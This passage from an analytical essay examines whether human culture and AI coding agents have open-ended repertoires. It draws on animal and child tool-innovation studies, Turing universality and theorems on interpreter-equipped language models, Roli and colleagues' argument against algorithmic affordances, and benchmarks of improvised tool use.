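| Effects on evolutionary dynamics | How they alter the course of evolution itself |

They single out the scope of variation, which they regard as open-ended in human culture and which researchers have mostly neglected. The animal cases suggest why the first two features would not be enough. The trained chimpanzees passed on a skill they had learned as adults, and whale songs spread between groups as well as from parent to child. According to Morgan, animal cultures, epigenetic inheritance and parental effects can all accumulate changes, but each eventually meets constraints and stops, whereas human culture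 "never has to stop".

Morgan also describes open-endedness as the ability to perform a nearly infinite set of behaviours. This covers only the number of behaviours, but his comparison with animals depends on the stronger claim that human culture keeps growing without levelling off. The historical record supports that claim only up to the present, and scholars have read too much into parts of it. *Complexity and technological evolution* examines two studies that others cite as proof that human culture is cumulative. One counted outstanding contributions in eleven academic fields, and the other traced how inventions such as the transistor grew out of earlier ones. The studies are evidence that contributions became more numerous and that inventions built on earlier ones, but not that culture became more complex.

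### Tools made from tools

Morgan and Feldman explain open-endedness by how individuals think. Morgan gives the example of making breakfast for his sons, which involves fetching the pots, combining the ingredients, cooking them and serving the result. Each of these subgoals has its own ordered steps. He suggests that animals cannot easily imagine long sequences or subgoals, and that this limits what their cultures can become. Borg and colleagues instead regard the ability to copy know-how as a key to the difference between human and animal cultures.

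An experiment with New Caledonian crows bears on Morgan's suggestion. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, von Bayern, Danel and colleagues (2018) gave eight wild-caught birds a transparent box with food inside. All eight first used long sticks to push the food out. The researchers then replaced the sticks with pieces too short to reach the food, some hollow and others thin enough to fit inside them. Four crows joined two pieces and got the food after handling the parts for four to six minutes. When the researchers varied the food's distance, these four began with a joined tool in 79% of trials with distant food and 29% of trials with food that a single piece could reach, though the difference was statistically significant for only two of them.

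In the last phase, even two joined pieces were too short. Two of the three crows tested kept making two-piece tools that didn't work. The third, Mango, added another piece to a tool he had already made, and later made tools of four pieces. Von Bayern and colleagues argue that he is unlikely to have found this solution by accident, but they describe the mental processes involved as opaque.

At least one bird, Mango, can use a finished tool as part of another. If Morgan is right, people must differ from other animals in how far they can extend such sequences or how varied the steps can be. Mango repeated one operation, joining sticks, whereas making breakfast combines several different ones. After the first join, the longer sticks extended his reach but let him do few new kinds of things.

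### The hook that children do not invent

Young children do badly on a task that looks no harder than the crows'. An experimenter shows a child a small bucket containing a sticker at the bottom of a tall transparent tube. The child has a straight pipe cleaner and can get the bucket out by bending it into a hook. *Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving are not predicted by divergent thinking or executive functions* describes a version in which the child first practises bending pipe cleaners around a pen. If the child has not succeeded after a minute, the experimenter demonstrates how to make a hook and the child tries again.

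*Making tools isn't child's play* (Beck, Apperly and colleagues, 2011) found that children aged three to five consistently failed to invent a hook, although children aged four to seven chose a hooked tool when they had one. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* puts the success rate at around 5% for children under five and about half for eight-year-olds. Children who had failed could make the hook after a demonstration, so their difficulty was not with dexterity or with understanding what hooks do. *The puzzling difficulty of tool innovation* (2014) reports that older children struggled to think of the components of the solution but could coordinate them, whereas younger children could not coordinate them even when experimenters supplied them.

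Orangutans can invent the hook, yet no orangutan culture has produced anything like human technology. This suggests that openness may belong to a culture more than to its individual members. Only one person needs to find a solution if others can learn it. Derex uses the term "collective brain" for the process by which many people, building on one another's work, produce things like smartphones that none of them could have invented alone. They don't need to understand why a tool works, because copying the most successful people tends to preserve improvements. Cultures can also lose complex tools. One explanation for such a loss in Tasmania is that changes in its population left too few opportunities to learn from skilled makers.

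Adults also fail to discover things they can learn. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes an experiment in which none of the 195 human participants in the first generation found the best strategy, but people could learn it and pass it on once a machine had discovered it. The researchers used pilot tests to find a strategy that was hard to discover but possible to teach, so the result shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

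Children may be better at making tools than the hook task suggests. University of Birmingham's *Paper explores children's tool innovation* summarises experiments in which children were much more likely to succeed at making a hook after using a ready-made one. Those aged four to seven did at least as well as birds of the crow family. This comparison is fairer because von Bayern's crows had also used a suitable tool before they had to build one. Children are inventive in other areas, too. *Where innovations flourish* cites two- and three-year-olds who make up words to fill gaps in their vocabulary, and experiments in which five-year-olds were better than adults at finding unusual causes or unusual uses for objects.

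A more basic reply is that a culture can't pass on what nobody has invented. If the members of a group could invent only a fixed set of things and combine them in a fixed number of ways, even perfect copying would not enlarge that set. The collective hypothesis is therefore more plausible as a claim about how far individual inventiveness can go than as a claim that individuals contribute nothing open-ended.

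### Repurposing and dead ends

A population that invents and copies well can still stop improving. In *Escaping optimization traps*, Winters (2019) simulated populations of individuals who try to solve problems and learn from one another. The populations often ended in what he calls optimization traps, having refined their solutions until change stopped.

A tool reaches such a dead end when every small change makes it worse at its job. Repurposing, or exaptation, gives the tool a new job. It may do that job poorly at first, so small changes can improve it again, and the results may later be useful for the original job. Borg and colleagues give an imaginary example. People who fish by throwing rocks tie a fibre to the rock so that they can pull it back. Later they join several fibres into a net and stop throwing rocks. Fibre first used to retrieve a rock is now used to catch fish, and improving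 the rock's shape would not have produced the net.

One lucky change of purpose only postpones the next dead end, because people will eventually refine the net as far as they can too. In Winters's model, populations escaped dead ends by exploring new problems fast enough that they always had new solutions to refine. The diversity and complexity of their solutions then reinforced each other, and both grew in an open-ended way. Individual invention started the accumulation, and social learning within groups helped sustain it over long periods. This supports a division of labour between individuals and culture, though only within a simulation. The populations would soon have run out of new problems to explore if the model had contained only a few.

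Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, distinguishes improving tools that use known natural effects from finding new effects to use, and attributes the open-endedness of human culture to finding new effects. In Borg and colleagues' fishing example, people can sharpen a stick, lengthen it and add a stone tip, but these changes only make it better at piercing fish. People who discover that certain leaves poison the water can catch fish without piercing them.

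## The view that agents that write code have open repertoires

Some AI researchers conclude that an agent that can write and run programs has no fixed list of actions, however few tools its designers gave it. Their reason is that programmers can arrange the same small set of instructions to sort a list, draw a map or decode a catalogue record. Writing a new program doesn't require new materials, whereas people couldn't poison fish until they had found a plant with the right chemistry.

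*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) makes this argument for a coding agent that rewrites its own software. The agent starts with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. But it works in Python, which is Turing-complete, which means that a Python program can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough memory and time. The paper argues that the system has the potential to build any computable machine, because code in such a language "can represent any computable process". The system raised its score on a set of software repairs from 20% to 50%, but the argument doesn't depend on this result, because it concerns what the agent could write.

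If the argument is right, the length of an agent's tool list reveals little about the range of things it can do. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that they come with as few as one tool, for shell commands, and as many as 109 or more. Extra tools may save work or give access to outside services, but the agent with one tool could write its own programs for any computation they perform.

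### What universality grants

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that follows a finite table of rules and reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. He showed that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape holds a description of it. This universal machine needs only a single arrangement, whereas Descartes had assumed that a machine needs a separate arrangement for each action.

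A language model on its own is not universal in this sense. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed numerical precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even if it writes out its reasoning. In a long enough text, the numbers that encode each token's position start to repeat, and very small values in the calculation round to zero.

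An agent can overcome this limit. Qiao and colleagues' agent combines transformers with a memory and a few simple tools that pass text to the model, write its output to memory, check whether to stop, and print the result. Each cycle reproduces one step of a Turing machine, so a computation of t steps takes at most t + 1 cycles. The memory it needs grows roughly in proportion to t plus the length of the input. Imitating a different machine requires different transformers but the same tools. If the transformers imitate a universal machine, one agent can run every program.

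The researchers also tested the loop on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. The model chose the next operation and computed it, while the tools only fetched and replaced text. At 30 operations, the loop raised the accuracy of three models by 18 to 35 percentage points over answering in one go. On short expressions, it sometimes did no better or did worse, because an error in any cycle makes the final answer wrong.

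A tool's memory matters more than the number of tools. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses models that have a finite number of internal states. If such a model has 8 states and a tool has 4, a single model with 32 states can do everything the pair can. An equivalent larger model exists for every tool with finite memory and a finite set of commands and replies. But a tool that provides a tape of unlimited length makes even a small model universal. For example, one small model with the tape can check whether two strings of any length are equal, while a model without tools needs at least 2²⁰ (1,048,576) states to do this for strings of 20 bits.

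An agent and its computer together have a finite number of states, so they can't compute everything that a Turing machine can with its endless tape. This limit hardly matters in practice because the number of states is so large that, for a memory of only one kilobyte, it has 2,467 digits. Running time matters more. A short program can try every 100-bit key to a cipher, but at a billion keys per second it would run for about 40 trillion years. Universality extends an agent's range beyond its tool list, but memory and time still limit it.

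Universality also doesn't guarantee that an agent will find the program it needs. Brainfuck, a programming language with only eight commands, can in principle express any computation. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how many times agents could run their code on each problem, from three to unlimited. More runs helped Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solve more Brainfuck problems, but agents that solved almost nothing with three runs still solved almost nothing with many more.

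### What a model gains from an interpreter

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, tried to prove that a language model can do more with a Python interpreter than without one. They started from a claim by Wu and colleagues that reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct answers, only changes how often the model produces solutions it could already produce. Wu and colleagues called this limit an "invisible leash", and Lin and Xu argue that tools remove it.

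Their theorems compare a text-only model with the same model connected to a tool. A trajectory y is the full text of one attempt at a problem x, including whatever the tool returns. Let q(y|x) be the probability that the text-only model produces y. The model's support is the set of trajectories that it has any chance of producing:

supp(q) = {y : q(y|x) > 0}

This set is too generous for practical purposes, since it includes solutions that the model would produce once in a trillion attempts. The empirical support leaves out everything below a threshold ε:

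supp_ε(q) = {y : q(y|x) ≥ ε}

The third set, the feasible support under a budget of B tokens, contains strategies instead of individual texts. Two trajectories follow the same strategy if they solve the problem by the same algorithm. A strategy is feasible if the model has some chance of carrying it out in at most B tokens, counting the prompt, the model's text and all tool input and output. This comes close to the second sense of "open-ended", a wider reach at a fixed budget.

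### A guess and a loop

Lin and Xu's first theorem states that, for some threshold and some family of problems, the empirical support of the model with a tool includes all of the text-only model's empirical support and more. They argue that it includes all of the text-only model's support because the model with the tool can always leave the tool unused, and can then write anything that the text-only model can write.

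For the second half they use a random oracle, an imaginary box that answers each new input with a random string of m bits and gives the same answer whenever that input returns. Suppose a problem requires the oracle's answer to x. The model with the tool can ask for it, whereas the text-only model has to guess, and each guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If p(y*|x) is the probability that the model with the tool produces a correct trajectory y*, then

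q(y*|x) = p(y*|x) · 2⁻ᵐ

When m = 20, a guess is right about one time in a million. If the model with the tool solves the problem in half of its attempts, the text-only model solves it in about 0.00005% of its own. With a threshold of 1%, the solution is in the empirical support of the model with the tool but not in that of the text-only model. With 256 guesses, the text-only model would still have only about a 1 in 4,096 chance of guessing correctly.

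The second theorem is about token budgets. Suppose a problem requires checking every number from 1 to n, and writing out one check takes 10 tokens. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, the limit on responses in Lin and Xu's experiments, a text-only model can write out at most 1,638 checks. A program that loops through the numbers takes a few dozen tokens, and raising n from a thousand to ten million adds only a few digits. The computer still performs every check, but the model doesn't have to write them out. As long as the program prints only a short result, any budget has a problem size beyond which the strategy is feasible only with the interpreter.

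The same reasoning applies to solving large systems of equations and searching networks. Lin and Xu extend it informally to files and other external memory, which let a model use an algorithm that needs more working memory than its input can hold. Later measurements agree with the basic idea. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that models solving competition problems consistently wrote shorter responses when they could run code, because a few lines of code replaced long arithmetic done by hand.

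### Up to 256 attempts at each problem

Lin and Xu tested their claims with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. They used reinforcement learning on 10,000 math problems to train a version that could run Python. They then measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, on three sets of problems. AIME24 and AIME25 each contain 30 problems from an American competition, and Omni-MATH-512 contains 512 hard problems from a larger collection.

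| Benchmark | Attempts per problem | With interpreter | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 1 | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| AIME24 | 256 | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME25 | 1 | 68.4% | 51.8% |
| AIME25 | 256 | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 1 | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 256 | 82.0% | 68.4% |

With 256 attempts, the models differ by only two problems on one AIME set and three on the other, so Omni-MATH-512 provides better evidence. There, the model with the interpreter solved about 79 problems that the text-only model never solved, and failed on about 9 that the text-only model did solve. These counts assume that the reported figures of 15.4% and 1.8% are percentages of the whole set.

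The interpreter also helped with problems that a standard algorithm doesn't solve directly. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how well each problem lends itself to computation. Even on the problems with the lowest ratings, the model with the interpreter was about 9 percentage points ahead after 256 attempts. One geometry problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers up to 100 allow a certain polygon to fit inside a circle. The model derived an equation by reasoning, then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and counted 940 that worked.

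Lin and Xu conclude that the interpreter breaks the "capability ceiling" of text-only models. But their experiment did not find a ceiling, because the text-only model's scores were still rising at 256 attempts on all three benchmarks. The experiment gives better evidence that the interpreter reduces the number of attempts a model needs. On Omni-MATH-512, the model with the interpreter solved 68.7% of the problems within 8 attempts, slightly more than the text-only model solved within 256.

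Some of the advantage may also come from training. Lin and Xu describe the model with the interpreter as trained by reinforcement learning, but label the text-only model in this comparison "Qwen3 8B". They also trained a text-only version, but it is unclear whether they used it here. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found that reinforcement learning with tools widened the range of problems an agent could solve, and that its lead over the untrained agent grew with more attempts. But earlier work on text-only reasoning found that untrained models often overtake trained ones when both get many attempts, so an untrained text-only model may be a strong baseline at 256 attempts.

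### What the first theorem does not establish

The two halves of the first proof concern different sets. Lin and Xu prove that the model with the tool keeps everything in the text-only model's plain support. But their theorem is about empirical support, and a trajectory can remain possible while its probability falls below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the text-only model finds a solution in 1.2% of its attempts. If the same model calls the interpreter in half of its attempts, it may find that solution in only 0.6% of them. The solution is then no longer in its empirical support, even though the model could still ignore the tool.

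The oracle example establishes a gain only above the threshold. A one-in-a-million probability is still above zero, so the correct trajectory was already in the text-only model's plain support. Lin and Xu's summary says that the plain support itself becomes strictly larger, but this does not follow from their proof.

The theorem can still be proved, because it only has to hold for one threshold and one family of problems. If the text-only model only guesses, and each guess is rare enough, its empirical support is empty, so the model with the tool trivially keeps all of it. But this argument doesn't support the general claim that a model loses nothing when it gains a tool.

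In practice, a tool can make a model perform worse, as the nine problems lost on Omni-MATH-512 suggest. In one comparison in *IMProofBench* (2025), which tests models on research-level mathematics, access to a code interpreter lowered performance by 10%. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 treats too many mathematical problems as programming tasks. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that an interpreter raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points but made the reasoning behind them worse. Running the model both with and without the tool avoids such losses but requires more attempts.

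The second theorem is better supported. A strategy is feasible if the model has any chance of using it within the budget, so lowering that chance doesn't matter as long as it stays above zero. The tool's instructions can lengthen the prompt enough to push a strategy just over the limit, but this is a small exception. The budget counts only tokens, not running time, so the program that would search for a key for 40 trillion years counts as feasible.

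### Supplied tools and built tools

Lin and Xu compare a model that has an interpreter with one that has none. Tool-building agents have an interpreter from the start and use it to make more tools, so the theorems do not automatically apply to them.

The random oracle shows the difference most clearly. Its answers follow no rule, so no program can reproduce them for all inputs, and an agent can't build the oracle and has to receive it from outside. Lin and Xu treat it as an idealised version of real hash functions such as SHA-256, which turn any input into a short, random-looking string. Because the SHA-256 method is public, an agent can program it, and a text-only model could in principle work out the result step by step instead of guessing. With a real hash function, the first theorem's example becomes another case of the second, in which the tool saves tokens.

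An agent that already has an interpreter also gains no new computable functions by writing programs, because any tool it builds must run on that interpreter. Qiao and colleagues' result fits this, since their agent is universal with a few fixed tools and never has to build another. In *CoCoDA*, Yu, Li and Zhao (2026) use this equivalence in their method for growing a tool library, treating each composite tool as a replacement for a sequence of primitive calls and counting the calls it saves. A tool that calls one primitive three times and another once replaces four calls with one, saving three. A second tool that calls the first one twice replaces eight primitive calls and saves seven. The agent gets the same results with fewer decisions, and has fewer tool descriptions to read when it searches the library.

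So the universality argument shows openness in number. This openness is stronger than the lamp switch's, because the agent can compute endlessly many different functions as well as repeat itself in endlessly many ways. The argument does not show newness in kind, because it counts every program the agent could later write as part of the starting repertoire. It also gives no reason to think that the agent will keep adding useful tools, since a universal machine can run the same program forever.

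Building tools can still let an agent do more within a fixed token budget, although the gain differs from the one that Lin and Xu proved. The catalogue parser, for example, takes 10,000 tokens to write and test and 100 to call. An agent that rewrites it for each of 50 tasks uses 505,000 tokens, while an agent that keeps it uses 15,000, about 34 times fewer. The saving never exceeds a factor of 101, however many tasks follow. The saving from using an interpreter instead of written-out reasoning has no such limit, because it grows with the size of the problem.

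A larger gain is possible when a program is too long to write within one task. Only finitely many programs fit into 50,000 tokens, so some functions have no program that short. An agent limited to 50,000 tokens per task can't write a program for such a function in one task, but it could write and store parts of the program over several tasks, then call the finished program in a later one. The function was computable from the start, but the agent can now compute it within a single task's budget. This requires a library that lasts between tasks, which Live-SWE-agent does not have.

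### Why supporters look to budgets

Supporters can accept that built tools add no computable function but reply that this is the wrong standard. By that standard, electronic computers added nothing to pencil and paper, since a clerk with enough paper and patience could follow any program by hand. Real agents have limited tokens, just as real clerks have limited paper and patience, so we should judge what an agent can do in a given setting by the resources it has there.

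This reply is convincing for the second sense. It also explains why a tool can be worth building even if the agent could manage without it. *Lomekwi* (2026) describes a simulated task with two ways to collect a set of keys. The agent can draw keys at random until it has them all, or it can find the parts of a machine, work out how they fit together and use the machine to get the remaining keys. Drawing at random slows down towards the end, because most draws repeat keys the agent already has. With ten equally likely keys, a full set takes about 29 draws on average. The researchers limit the agent to 1.2 times the expected number of actions for drawing. Both methods can succeed within that limit, but in the cases they study, an agent that builds the machine is much more likely to finish in time.

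However, if budgets are what matter, it also matters whether agents use them well. A tool is worth building only if it is used repeatedly, so the agent has to judge which tasks will recur. *AllocBench* (2026) tests this judgement by limiting how many tools an agent may create during a series of tasks, and pairs each test with an abstract version of the same budgeting problem. Leading models from several developers handled the abstract version but failed to apply the same reasoning when deciding which tools to build. Further training on the abstract problem did not reliably help. Lin and Xu's second theorem guarantees that a strategy that uses fewer resources exists for large enough problems, but an agent that misjudges when to build may use up its budget on tools it never needs again.

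## The view that no algorithm can have an open repertoire

A universal machine can carry out any computation, but Roli and colleagues argue that finding a new use for an object is not a computation and that no algorithm can do it. They define an algorithm as any process that can run on a universal Turing machine, whether or not it stops, so their argument covers language models, scaffolds and every tool an agent builds. If they are right, an AI agent's repertoire can include an unlimited number of actions but can never gain a new kind of action.

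### The screwdriver, the engine block and the toy bricks

The argument starts from the claim that nobody can list all of an object's uses in advance. People make screwdrivers to tighten screws, but they also use them to open paint cans, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. Roli and colleagues call the number of uses indefinite, not necessarily infinite, because an object's affordances change with an agent's goals and abilities. How we divide an object into parts also depends on its use. Someone explaining how a car moves picks out the engine and the wheels, while someone who wants to fry eggs on it needs only a hot surface.

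They also claim that no use of an object can be deduced from another. An engine block drives a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold wine bottles in its cylinders, weigh down papers or crack coconuts. A paperweight needs only mass, while cracking a coconut takes a hard, sharp corner, so the block's use as a paperweight doesn't imply that it can crack coconuts.

Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm works deductively within a predefined ontology, the stock of objects, properties and operations it can represent. A planning program could discover that an engine block can crack coconuts if it were given that the block has rigid, sharp corners, that breakable things break when they hit such corners, and that coconuts are breakable. Without this information, it would never discover this use, however long it planned. They say the same of statistical learning, arguing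 that a program that keeps improving its estimate of how well engine blocks hold down paper will never find that they can crack coconuts.

Roli and colleagues compare a program's possibilities to toy bricks. The bricks fit together in an enormous number of ways, or an unlimited number if the supply never runs out, but the rules for joining them are fixed. A builder who also has adhesive tape and a cutter can make bricks of any shape and join them at any angle, so nobody can list the parts and rules beforehand. They think people are like this builder, while algorithms are limited to the bricks and their fixed rules.

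### Why they think only organisms have goals

An agent without the goal of opening a coconut has no reason to notice that a corner could open it. Roli and colleagues argue that only organisms can have goals, because only organisms maintain themselves. A cell's enzymes drive the reactions that produce the cell's parts, including more enzymes, so the parts exist because of one another. An organism dies if it loses this organisation, which is why some things are good for it and others bad. Nothing is good or bad for a program in this way, so they conclude that a program has no goals and therefore no affordances.

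Roli and colleagues deny that giving an algorithm a body would help. Suppose a robot must open coconuts, and its only possible tool is an engine block that it uses as a paperweight. It might bump into the block while moving at random and register that the block is hard and sharp. But it could not tell that these properties matter to its task while the block's ability to move left does not. If the solution takes several such discoveries, and none follows from the others, the robot gets no sign of progress until it succeeds, and Roli and colleagues call such success blind luck.

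Johannes Jaeger, one of the three, extended the argument to language models in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). He points out that in a cell the genes code for the proteins that read the genes, so the cell's "software" and "hardware" produce each other. In a computer the two are separate, and engineers have to supply the sensors and motors through which a program interacts with the world. Jaeger also argues that an organism lives in a large world, where information is scarce or misleading and most problems aren't clearly defined, whereas a program lives in a small world made up of its code, its data and the computer it runs on, where every problem is well defined. On this view, training a language model on more text doesn't get it out of its small world, because the correlations it finds are "fully precoded in the data".

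### The objections they answer

Roli and colleagues extend their view to deep learning, which seems to be a counterexample because neural networks find patterns that nobody specified. They concede that such a network has no explicitly predefined ontology, but say that the algorithm and the training set-up still define one implicitly. People also choose the function that the training maximises. They are also unpersuaded by programs that surprise their makers. A chess program's moves, however unexpected, follow from the rules of chess, so the surprise only reflects how little of the calculation a human observer can follow.

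The conclusion is limited to systems equivalent to Turing machines, so it does not rule out an open repertoire for future machines of another kind, such as robots made from living cells.

The objection they take most seriously is that no experiment may be able to distinguish an organism from a program that mimics one. They mention a dot of red light in a San Francisco museum that dodges visitors' hands, seemingly on purpose, though a simple feedback mechanism controls it. They reply that organisms also maintain and repair themselves, and that a theory of agency based on self-maintenance explains more than one that treats organisms as evolved input-output devices. That may be a good reason to think that organisms are agents, but it doesn't show that a program couldn't find the same uses for things. A program that behaved exactly like an organism would have to find them.

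### Uses that nobody can list

Nobody can list an object's uses in advance, but it doesn't follow that no program can produce them. A simple program can print every possible text in order of length, without being given any uses. It will eventually print "crack the coconut on a corner of the engine block", along with every other use that anyone will ever describe in English. The program is useless in practice. The coconut example has 49 characters, and even with only 26 letters and a space there are about 1.4 × 10⁷⁰ texts of that length, nearly all of them nonsense. The hard part is picking out the useful candidates, and our inability to list uses in advance doesn't show that a program can't do this.

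The claim that no use of an object follows from another also doesn't show that a program can't find new uses, because the program can deduce them from something other than a known use. In Roli and colleagues' own example, the planner deduces from the block's corners, not from its use as a paperweight, that it can crack coconuts.

Some proponents of this view compare it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any formal model of an organism leaves out some of its behaviour, they say, and extending the model to cover that behaviour always leaves out something else. At most, this shows that every fixed program misses some use, which another program might still find. Organisms miss uses too. The chimpanzees in van Leeuwen's experiment never solved the peanut box without a trained companion to watch.

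### What a learning program has fixed in advance

A program that gets feedback from the world can acquire facts that its designers never gave it. For example, a robot could strike objects against one another and record what happens. If a coconut opens on the corner of an engine block, the robot stores that fact. The program processes its inputs by fixed rules, but nobody could have deduced the fact from the program, because the inputs come from outside it.

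The rules fix the form in which the robot stores what it learns, but a fixed form can still represent many things that nobody anticipated. A drawing program that stores shapes as the coordinates of their corners can represent a toy brick cut in any way, even though its designer never listed the possible cuts. The tape and the cutter are therefore less of a problem for algorithms than Roli and colleagues suggest.

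If "ontology" means a list of concepts such as "coconut" and "breakable", a learned model doesn't have a predefined one. If it means whatever the algorithm, training and sensors make possible, every program has one, but people do too. Human eyes respond only to a narrow band of wavelengths, but people learned about X-rays by building instruments that turn them into visible images. A program with a camera could examine the same images.

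Jaeger would answer that an organism grows its own eyes, whereas engineers make the camera. Their origins do differ, but that doesn't limit what an organism or a machine can learn from what it sees. The broad meaning also makes the claim true by definition, since anything a program does will turn out to have been implicit in its ontology, so no experiment could count against it. Whether reading binary catalogue records was new in kind for the openlibrary agent depended on the same choice of description.

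The robot could still open the coconut by blind luck, but it might need many tries. Suppose the task takes three steps in the right order, and the robot has 20 possible moves at each step. A robot that notices only the final success may have to try 8,000 sequences, while one that recognises each correct step needs at most 60 tries. Roli and colleagues are right that recognising partial progress is crucial. But a system that has learned from text or earlier trials that brittle things break on hard edges has a reason to pay attention to a hard edge when it needs to open a nut.

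Evolution shows that blind search can also succeed, since mutations occur without foresight of what will prove useful. Roli and colleagues hold that all organisms, even bacteria to some extent, exploit new affordances, and that heritable variation can capture and pass on useful actions. A lack of foresight therefore can't by itself keep a robot from finding new uses, though it may make the search hopelessly slow. Simulated evolution has tended to level off, which gives Roli and colleagues some support, but results from particular simulations don't prove a limit on all algorithms.

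### Whether a borrowed goal is enough

A repertoire depends on what an agent can do towards a goal, and the goal can come from someone else. This holds even if programs have no goals of their own, which Roli and colleagues may be right about. For example, a mechanic who improvises a part for a customer's car finds a new use for a piece of metal, even though the customer is the one who wants the car to run. If "affordance" refers only to an agent's own goals, a program without goals has no affordances by definition, but we can still ask whether it finds new uses for things for its user.

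Roli and colleagues also argue that AI agents aren't really agents because their inputs entirely determine their outputs, so nothing they do comes from an internal organisation with a history. This argument fits a program without memory better than an agent with a tool library. An agent that stored a parser last month will handle the same request differently today than it did before. Even if everything the agent has ever received counts as its input, its stored tools are the sort of history that Roli and colleagues say is missing.

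Other writers dispute that only organisms can be self-determining. *Conscious enactive computation* (2018) reports Villalobos's argument that a Turing machine can meet Humberto Maturana's conditions for self-determination. Roli and colleagues also draw on Maturana's work on self-producing systems. Jaeger himself accepts that software can imitate self-producing processes, but he thinks the result is extremely unlikely to count as alive.

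He also calls it trivially true that computers can approximate physical processes. If a computer approximated a person's brain closely enough, it should come up with much the same uses for an engine block as the person would. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to hold that brains do something computers cannot even approximate. *What Is Consciousness?* (2021), which makes the same claim about affordances and Turing machines, argues that the mind must be partly quantum. But quantum physics isn't enough, because a Turing machine can compute anything an ordinary quantum computer can, though more slowly. The paper therefore also discusses "Trans-Turing-Systems" beyond familiar quantum computers. The existence of such systems is a much stronger assumption than the claim that a screwdriver has many uses.

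### The coconut in the training text

A current language model could probably suggest cracking a coconut on an engine block. This would be weak evidence against Roli and colleagues, because the model might be repeating their own paper, which gives that answer and has been public since January 2022. Their central claim is about properties that nobody has put into the system, so an answer from the training text would not refute it.

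This does undermine the example, though. The coconut was supposed to be out of a program's reach unless the program already had the relevant properties and rules. A language model picks these up from text that people wrote for other purposes, without anyone entering them one by one. Roli and colleagues can say that the properties and rules were implicit in the text, but people also learn most uses of tools from others. If a use counted as new only when nobody had ever described it, very little of what any one person does with tools would be new.

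In a harder kind of problem, every object is familiar but nobody has described the particular combination. Most experiments on improvised tool use by language models use problems of this kind. Solving one would show that a model can apply known properties to a new purpose. Roli and colleagues could accept even that result, since they allow that algorithms recombine what they have.

### Everyday objects in unusual jobs

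Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, compared language models with children aged three to seven and with adults. In one problem, someone has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The choices were a plant pot, which would help; a coffee lid, which people associate with the sleeve but which wouldn't help; and a succulent, which is irrelevant. The 42 children chose the useful object 85.2% of the time on such problems, and the 30 adults 95.7%. A second task asked which object goes best with the usual tool, so the lid was the right answer.

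The models, which included GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, were almost as good as people at matching associated objects but much worse at choosing useful ones. Big Think's *Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task* reports that GPT-4 did best, with 76%. Asked to draw a circle, the weaker models often chose a ruler instead of a teapot, which has a round base that can be traced. Yiu and colleagues concluded that language models are efficient at imitation, but that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for innovation with tools. GPT-4 scored only about nine percentage points below the children, which already suggested that the gap might be a matter of degree.

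The MacGyver problem set, from the same period, requires a full solution instead of a choice. One problem is to get debris out of a deep pool with a short skimmer, a broken foam noodle, leaking goggles and a pair of long tongs. In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) gave 100 of these problems to GPT-4.1-mini and had GPT-5.2 grade the answers. The solutions scored 3.44 out of 5 for feasibility. When they told the model to first list each object's parts and physical properties, the feasibility score rose only to 3.52 and the solutions became less creative.

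For their own benchmark, Qian and colleagues had GPT-5.2 describe about 3,800 household objects, divide them into parts and write down 157,000 uses of those parts, ordinary and improvised. GPT-5.2 then turned selected uses into about 14,000 problems. The solver reads descriptions of several objects and must choose the right object and the right part of it. A typical solution is to cut the tape on a box with the jagged edge of a key.

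*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) replaced the descriptions with images that a model can inspect one at a time.

| Test | Solver | Right object | Right object and part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% |
| Text | GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% |
| Text | People (sample of 100 problems) | 45.0% | 14.6% |
| Images | Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.7% | 24.0% |
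| Images | GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 19.2% |
| Images | Qwen3-VL-4B | 39.3% | 15.6% |
| Images | Qwen3-VL-4B after special training | 58.3% | 41.7% |

These scores are low, but random guessing on the text version would find the right part only about 2% of the time, and the ten people whom Qian and colleagues tested on it did worse than the best model. The researchers attribute the human result to the strain of tracking so many written details. Whatever the cause, the results on the text version don't support the idea that people can do something here that programs can't.

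The scoring is also strict, because each problem has one correct answer, which GPT-5.2 chose, and a different solution that would work in real life counts as a failure. The people in the study rated the case for the official answers at only 3.58 out of 5. GPT-5.2 picked the intended part in fewer than one in five of the problems it had written. It had started from the answer when writing each one, which is evidently easier than finding the answer from the problem.

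Some of the failures resemble those of Roli and colleagues' robot. In one variant of the text test, models had to request the description of each object. GPT-5.2 took an average of 2.6 turns, and its score fell from 14.2% to 8.3% on the same sample of problems. When it chose both the wrong object and the wrong part, it had requested the right object's description only 8.3% of the time, so it often settled on an idea before seeing the evidence.

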